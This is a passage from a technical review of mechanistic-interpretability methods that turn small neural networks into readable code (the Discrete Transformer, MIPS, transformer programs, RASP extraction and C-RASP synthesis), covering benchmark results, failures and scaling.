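The totals differ only slightly, but they don't show how the tasks were selected. MIPS failed on 30 of the 62 tasks in its own benchmark, and only three of those 30 are among the 24 compared here. The Discrete Transformer also fails on all three, so the comparison contains no integer task that it solves and MIPS does not.

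Unlike MIPS, the new method can handle tasks with continuous quantities, because it doesn't need hidden states that form separate points. Zhang and colleagues list five such tasks. The extracted code has a typical error of 0.0000004 for an exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent numbers more weight, and 0.009 for the height of a falling object. For the other three (a linear drop, a quadratic drop and a damped oscillator), the training losses are below one millionth, but these measure the networks' error rather than the code's.

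### Earlier answers as memory

The Discrete Transformer has no hidden state that it updates from step to step, yet it solves tasks that depend on the whole sequence so far, such as the running total. It can do this because Zhang and colleagues train it on these tasks to predict each answer from both the original inputs and the earlier answers.

The extracted code for the running total has one step:

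$$\text{new total} = \text{previous total} + \text{new number}.$$

Without the previous total, the tenth answer would depend on ten separate inputs. The network has one layer with two heads, so it can combine only three numbers, one from the current position and one from each head. Running parity becomes just as easy, since the two-bit parity formula above can compute the new parity from the previous parity and the new bit.

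The printed programs calculate all answers in one pass, from a sequence that already contains the earlier answers. This suggests that the tests supplied correct earlier answers, so one mistake could not cause others. The code for the running total finds each new number by looking exactly nine places back. This fits ten inputs followed by the answers, but with any other number of inputs, someone would have to change the distance by hand.

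Earlier answers also make the motion tasks manageable. In the spring task, an object's position changes under an outside push $x_t$ and a spring that pulls it back. At each step, the velocity changes by the push minus the last position, and the position changes by the new velocity. The network never receives the velocity, but the last two positions reveal it, because the last velocity is $y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}$. The next position is therefore

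$$y_t = y_{t-1} + (y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}) + x_t - y_{t-1} = y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t.$$

The extracted code simplifies to this formula. It also contains a longer expression that looks meaningful, but its terms cancel and leave a constant of about −0.01, which has almost no effect. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two positions from the network, it found an equivalent formula that uses older ones:

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}.$$

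Correct code can look quite unlike the usual form of a physical law. In the gravity task, the shortest formula for the next position is

$$y_t = 2y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t-1.$$

The extracted program instead simplifies to approximately

$$y_t = 1.5y_{t-1}-0.5y_{t-3}+x_t+0.5x_{t-1}-1.5.$$

The two formulas agree whenever the earlier positions follow the law, because the second comes from using the law at the previous step to replace $y_{t-2}$. A reader would have to work this out to recognize gravity in the code.

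### Why four tasks failed

On the four failed tasks, the code's average squared error is close to the network's training loss. The networks had not learned the tasks, so better code extraction would not have helped.

| Task | Network's training loss | Squared error of the code | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 112 | 112 | Velocity in the other direction |
| Division by three | 0.220 | 0.220 | Remainder so far |
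| Balanced parentheses | 0.0208 | 0.0210 | Number of open parentheses |
| Bit addition | 0.0249 | 0.0222 | Carry |

MIPS failed on the first three for a different reason. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a recurrent network could learn with 100% accuracy, so the network had learned these three, but MIPS could not turn the network into correct code.

The last column suggests a common cause for the training failures, although Zhang and colleagues' figures do not establish one. For the running total, the network needs to remember only the previous answer. That is not enough for the failed tasks, so the network has to reconstruct the missing information from several earlier numbers.

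In the magnetic field problem, an object moves in two dimensions, and its velocity in each direction affects its motion in the other. The output is a single list of numbers. If these are positions along one axis, each depends on the previous three positions and three of the force inputs, or six numbers in total, compared with three for the spring. The selected network is the same size as the one for gravity, with two layers of two heads and three sub-networks, and its typical error is about 10.6.

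In the **division by three** task, the input is a binary number and the output is its quotient, one bit at a time from the left. The selected network's accuracy of 67% is poor, since always answering 0 would get about 60% of bits right on random ten-bit numbers. As in long division, each quotient bit depends on the remainder so far. The last two input bits and the last two quotient bits are generally enough to determine this remainder, so with the current bit, the rule needs five numbers. The selected network can combine only three, but the search also included larger networks that could collect all five, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

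In the balanced parentheses task, the output is 1 if the string so far is balanced and 0 otherwise. Earlier answers don't show how many parentheses are open, and the network can't count them with one head as a transformer program can. Most prefixes are unbalanced, which makes the 98% accuracy less impressive. On random strings of ten parentheses, always answering 0 would be right about 95% of the time.

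**Bit addition.** The carry into a column, which does not appear in the answer, can be computed from the previous column's two input bits and answer bit. If the input bits are equal, the carry equals either of them. If they differ, the carry is the opposite of the answer bit. The network for this task was the largest on the benchmark, with two layers of four heads and four sub-networks, and it came close to a full solution.

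The recurrent network can store the carry in its hidden state, and MIPS turned it into a short adding program. If `a` and `b` are the current bits, the central step is:

```
answer = a ^ b ^ carry
carry = (a + b + carry) > 1
```

Here `^` gives the parity of the bits. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a formal verification language, and proved that it adds all pairs of ten-bit numbers correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested their programs only on examples.

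### Formulas that fit only the tested range

Even an accuracy of 1.00 does not mean that the code contains the general rule. One task asks for a running total modulo 3, the remainder after division by three. MIPS recovered the direct rule, `(previous + new) % 3`. The Discrete Transformer's code has no remainder operation. If $s$ is the previous answer plus the new number, its output is approximately

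$$\frac{0.56}{2.53-s}-\frac{0.66}{s+0.59}+0.155s+0.90.$$

| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

If every new number is 0, 1 or 2, then $s$ never exceeds 4 and the formula is always right after rounding. But the formula is a curve through only five points, $s = 0$ to $4$, and it fails at $s = 5$. A reader would probably also not recognize it as a remainder.

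The choice of tasks also limits what the results show. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, whose rules they could not write with the available formula operators. This excludes many problems that depend on comparing or rearranging symbols, including several that transformer programs attempt. The 24 tasks also omit the sum of the last three numbers, which was in the MIPS benchmark and requires only addition, so the limited operators don't explain every omission.

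Combining numbers from many positions is also difficult, because each head copies only one number. Summing the last seven numbers, a task MIPS solved, would take six heads in a single layer, or more layers that combine partial sums. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that use many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. By contrast, a transformer program's numerical head can add whole-number values from any number of matching positions in one layer.

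## How the accuracy gap to standard transformers changes with task and size

On the benchmark's short inputs, transformer programs are nearly as accurate as standard transformers on most algorithmic tasks. Doubling the maximum input length and the vocabulary size makes both less accurate, but the programs' accuracy falls much further, and the gap can exceed 50 percentage points. Training seems to be the main cause, because the networks can still represent correct programs for several of the larger tasks.

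### The gap at the standard size

Standard transformers beat transformer programs on every benchmark task except the two histograms. Friedman and colleagues show the standard transformers' scores in a chart, but the gap can't be larger than the program's error rate. A program that gets 99.79% of tokens right can be at most 0.21 percentage points less accurate than a standard transformer.

| Task | Transformer program | Largest possible gap |
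|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 99.83% | 0.17 points |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 0.21 points |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30% | 0.70 points |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09% | 0.91 points |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69% | 24.31 points |

A large accuracy gap is possible only on frequency ranking. The small gaps on sorting and reversal are weak evidence that transformer programs and standard transformers are equally good, because the training data can cover most of the possible inputs.

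These are token accuracies, and the gap in whole-answer accuracy is unknown. Lee and colleagues measured whole-answer accuracy, but they did not train standard transformers or test larger versions of the tasks.

### Doubling the length and the vocabulary

Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length from 8 to 16, then also raised the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. They repeated the search over network sizes for both transformer programs and standard transformers.

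The larger versions test generalization much more strictly. For reversal and sorting, the number of possible inputs rises from 19,530 to about 7.6 billion when only the length increases, and to about $4 \times 10^{15}$ when both the length and the vocabulary increase. A training set of 16,000 examples covers almost none of these inputs. Training also searches a larger space, because each variable has 16 possible values instead of 8. A predicate is therefore one of $16^{16}$ possible tables, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, compared with $8^8$, or about 17 million, at the standard size.

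Both the transformer programs and the standard transformers got worse, and in the hardest setting the programs fell more than 50 points behind. The task with this gap is probably reversal, because a gap that large requires the program to score below 50%, and the best reversal program at this size scored 48.19%. If so, the standard transformer scored at least 98%.

Sochirca and colleagues give exact figures for the programs on five tasks. They kept the network sizes from the 2023 paper and did not train standard transformers.

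| Task | Length 8, vocabulary 8 | Length 16, vocabulary 8 | Length 16, vocabulary 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 99.95% | 99.92% | 99.93% |
| Sorting | 99.98% | 99.12% | 88.09% |
| Reversal | 99.74% | 62.84% | 42.06% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.07% | 74.75% | 53.76% |
| Double histogram | 64.11% | 81.74% | 71.30% |

The histogram score barely changes, because one counting head solves the task at any size. The double histogram score shows no trend, which fits how widely it varies between seeds.

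Sorting accuracy falls by less than a point with the longer inputs, then by another 11 points with the larger vocabulary. This may be because the additive sorting method described earlier needs one counting head for every symbol but the last, regardless of input length. It needs four heads for five symbols and 12 for 13. At 88% accuracy per token, only about 17% of 14-token lists would be entirely correct if errors were independent.

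Reversal shows the opposite pattern, with a loss of 37 points from the longer inputs and 21 from the larger vocabulary. The short algorithm for reversal does not grow with input length, but a set of separate rules for each position does. With the longer inputs, the first output token has 14 possible sources instead of six. Guesses are also less likely to be correct with more symbols, but this explains little of the 21-point loss. If a program got some of the tokens right and guessed the rest, going from five symbols to 13 would lower its accuracy by only about six points.

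### Does more data help?

The students repeated these experiments with between 5,000 and 100,000 examples. The table gives token accuracy in percent.

| Task and setting | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, length 16, vocabulary 8 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Reversal, length and vocabulary 16 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| Sorting, length and vocabulary 16 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
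| Frequency ranking, length and vocabulary 16 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

More data nearly doubled accuracy on reversing longer inputs. It barely affected frequency ranking, and sorting accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 examples.

The gain on reversal may not come only from more varied examples. If the number of passes through the data stayed at 250, five times as many examples also meant five times as many training steps, and the temperature fell more slowly. Training longer on the smaller dataset would separate these effects.

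The students attribute the last drop in the second row, from 54.9% to 51.0%, to overfitting. This is doubtful, because more data usually makes overfitting less likely. Chance is a simpler explanation, because their two experiments at the usual dataset size gave 42.1% and 47.2% in this setting, a larger difference than the drop.

### The modified method on larger tasks

Lai-Dang and colleagues tested their modified method on larger versions of reversal, sorting and frequency ranking. On reversal, accuracy fell from 99.99% to 83.11% with longer inputs, and to 59.35% when the vocabulary was also larger. On sorting, accuracy was still 87.6% in the hardest setting.

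The modified method seems to help with reversal. In the hardest setting, it scores 11 points above the best result from the 2023 search, despite using 10,000 training examples instead of 16,000. With the smaller vocabulary, it also scores above the 78.0% that the students got with the original method and 100,000 examples. However, each figure is a single score with no reported spread across seeds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

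The modified method shows no sign of improving on the original at sorting. In the hardest setting, the students' unmodified programs reached 88.09% accuracy, slightly more than the modified method, even without a search over network sizes.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also report that their programs consistently beat standard transformers on sorting. This conflicts with the 2023 result, where standard transformers did better on every task except the histograms. The modified method scored 99.86% at the standard size, so any standard transformer it beat there must have scored lower. The comparison therefore depends on how well each study trained its standard transformers.

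### How the standard transformers were trained

Both papers describe almost the same baseline, a standard transformer with two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. It is trained for up to 100 epochs with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.0003, settings that come from Weiss and colleagues.

The main stated difference is the amount of data. Over 100 epochs, 16,000 examples give 32,000 training steps, while 10,000 give only 20,000. At the standard size, 10,000 examples also cover at most about half of all sorting inputs, instead of four fifths. Fewer training steps or lower coverage could have weakened the 2025 baseline. The standard transformers in the 2025 study also did worse than those in the 2023 study on all five language datasets.

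The 2023 comparison favored the programs in some ways and the standard transformers in others. Friedman and colleagues chose the programs' learning rate and other settings after initial experiments on these same tasks, but took the standard transformers' settings from earlier work. They also searched eight network shapes for the programs and only four for the standard transformers. However, they could use the standard transformers' best epoch, while the programs had to finish annealing. These differences are not likely to explain a gap of 50 points.

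The two kinds of network have similar numbers of layers and heads, but the standard transformer has far more adjustable values. In a standard transformer with eight heads per layer, each head has about 33,000 weights. A categorical head at the standard size has a predicate with 64 scores (256 at length 16), plus a few more for choosing which variables to read. A large part of the standard transformer's advantage could come from this extra freedom during training, even on tasks whose solutions need very little of it.

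### Do the restrictions rule out the solutions?

A transformer program can fail either because no correct program fits in its network or because training does not find one. Friedman and colleagues think that training is the main problem, since a person can write a perfect program for many of the tasks.

This explanation is convincing for reversal, where the hand-initialization experiment showed that a two-layer network can hold a nearly perfect solution at length 16.

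To sort with 13 symbols, the additive method needs 12 counting heads. The largest network in the 2023 search has exactly that many, with four in each of its three layers. A smaller network would need a different method, so limited size could account for some of the errors on sorting.

Frequency ranking may be impossible for networks of the size used in the 2023 search. A single lookup table for the whole task would be impossibly large, and comparing values in pairs also takes many tables as the number of symbols grows. There are 15 pairs with six symbols and 91 with 14. At three tables per pair, this simple method would need 273 tables for 14 symbols, while the largest network in the search has 12. A program that needs fewer tables may still exist.

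### What hard attention can't do

Theory also gives a reason to think the restrictions matter. Categorical heads use hard attention, and Friedman and colleagues note, citing two theoretical papers, that transformers limited to hard attention are less expressive than standard ones.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention can't recognize parity or Dyck-2 at every length. Parity asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so changing any symbol changes the answer. The proof fixes some of the input symbols in a way that draws the attention heads toward them. Most symbols remain free, but the output then depends on only a limited number of them, however long the input is. A long enough string therefore has a free symbol that doesn't affect the output. Flipping it changes the correct answer but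 not the output, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two strings.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved more generally that hard-attention transformers can recognize only languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Parity, the Dyck languages and majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros) all lie outside this class. The limit no longer holds if a head can average over several equally good matches, which lets transformers recognize majority and Dyck-1.

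These theorems have little bearing on the benchmark, because they concern a fixed network on inputs of unlimited length. A program with three layers of eight categorical heads can copy 24 tokens to a single position. The longest inputs have only 14 or 15 ordinary tokens, so the program does not have to ignore any of them.

Most of the programs also have numerical heads. A single numerical head can depend on the whole input, so the proofs do not apply to it.

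Without numerical heads, accuracy fell sharply on the histogram tasks but not on the Dyck languages, even though hard attention can't recognize the Dyck languages when inputs can be any length. At length 16, accuracy seems to depend more on how easily training can find a workable method than on these theoretical limits.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

If the restrictions make training harder, researchers can instead train an ordinary transformer and look for a program afterward. Bakalova and colleagues did this with small networks that shared GPT-2's general design.

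The method first rewrites the network as a program in a dialect of RASP whose attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. The translation is exact if each layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The program can be very long. For finding the most frequent token, a network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a network with four layers of four heads becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

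The method then removes every part that barely affects the output. It also replaces learned tables with simple rules, such as "key equals query", where possible. On the task of finding the most frequent token, both networks shrink to equivalent three-line programs.

A program counts as a success if it gives the same complete output as the network on at least 90% of random inputs. The researchers keep the shortest successful program. The 90% threshold is a weaker guarantee than the exact conversion of a transformer program, because the extracted code may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

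The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the share of answers that are entirely correct.

| Task | Layers × heads | Accuracy up to length 50 | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of bits | 1 × 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | 1 × 1 | 97.8% | 100.0% | Yes |
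| Copying distinct tokens | 2 × 1 | 100.0% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying distinct tokens | 4 × 4 | 100.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Reversing distinct tokens | 2 × 1 | 100.0% | 99.2% | Yes |
| Reversing distinct tokens | 2 × 4 | 100.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Parity | 4 × 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 4 × 2 | 50.0% | 0.0% | No |

On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to the longer inputs, and the method recovered a program from it. The method failed on every network that did not generalize, including some that were perfectly accurate on inputs up to length 50. It recovered no program for the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens.

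The link was weaker on 17 formal languages, where networks generalized on 14 and the method recovered programs for nine. The method worked for balanced brackets with a maximum nesting depth of 2, 4 or 12, but not 3. Depth 3 seems unlikely to need a less readable algorithm, so the failure probably comes from how that particular network used layer normalization.

The program for depth 4 counts open brackets by averaging, using the single start marker as a reference. An ordinary transformer can count tokens for the histogram task in much the same way. The program then allows an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if any are open, and the end of the string if none are.

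### Are the restrictions needed?

These results show that ordinary training can produce short, readable algorithms without the restrictions of transformer programs. A network with one layer and one head learned to sort, which transformer programs do with hundreds of lines of heuristics. Its attention favors the smallest number larger than the current one. This resembles the "less than" comparison that a transformer program's predicate can't express.

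However, the tasks are easier than they sound, because these networks write their answers one token at a time and can read what they have already written. To reverse a list of distinct tokens, a network only has to find its most recent output token in the input and write the token that comes before it there. It doesn't have to calculate a mirror position, the step that makes reversal hard for transformer programs.

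The long sorting inputs are also unusually easy. The numbers are distinct and come from a set of 150, so a list of more than 100 contains over two thirds of them. Each number in the sorted list is therefore usually only one or two higher than the one before it, which may be why the network did better on long lists than on short ones.

The amount of training data differs as well. A network trained on 64 fresh examples per step for up to 30,000 steps could see up to 1.9 million examples, compared with 10,000 or 16,000 in the transformer program studies. A fair test would give both kinds of network the same data and the same answer format.

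Ordinary training is also sensitive to the seed. Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight successful tasks. They recovered programs from 56 of the 80 networks, including all ten for sorting but only one for a task that involves counting from one number to another.

Some networks may not contain a short program. Six networks were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs. When the researchers required a match only up to length 50, they could simplify three of them but not the other three. The restrictions on transformer programs guarantee that code can be extracted exactly, even when the method consists of many special cases, but they do not make the code short or general.

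### Searching for programs directly

A third approach searches for the program directly, without using a neural network. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for finding programs in C-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose programs count positions and compare the counts. The search takes example strings as input, some in the target language and some not.

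The method uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a candidate program. It keeps changes that help and sometimes accepts harmful ones, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. This differs from the annealing of transformer programs because every candidate is already a discrete program, so there is no soft model that could lose accuracy during conversion.

The tool takes at most five minutes to find and verify a program for each of its benchmarks. Friedman and colleagues needed five to fifteen minutes to train one model, or roughly three to ten hours for the 40 runs in a full search. The tasks and hardware differ, so this comparison is only rough.

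C-RASP also covers only some of the tasks transformer programs are used for. Its programs produce counts and true-or-false answers, which suits tasks such as recognizing majority. Reversal and sorting require a whole sequence as output, so this kind of search is not yet an alternative for these tasks, where transformer programs lose the most accuracy at larger sizes.
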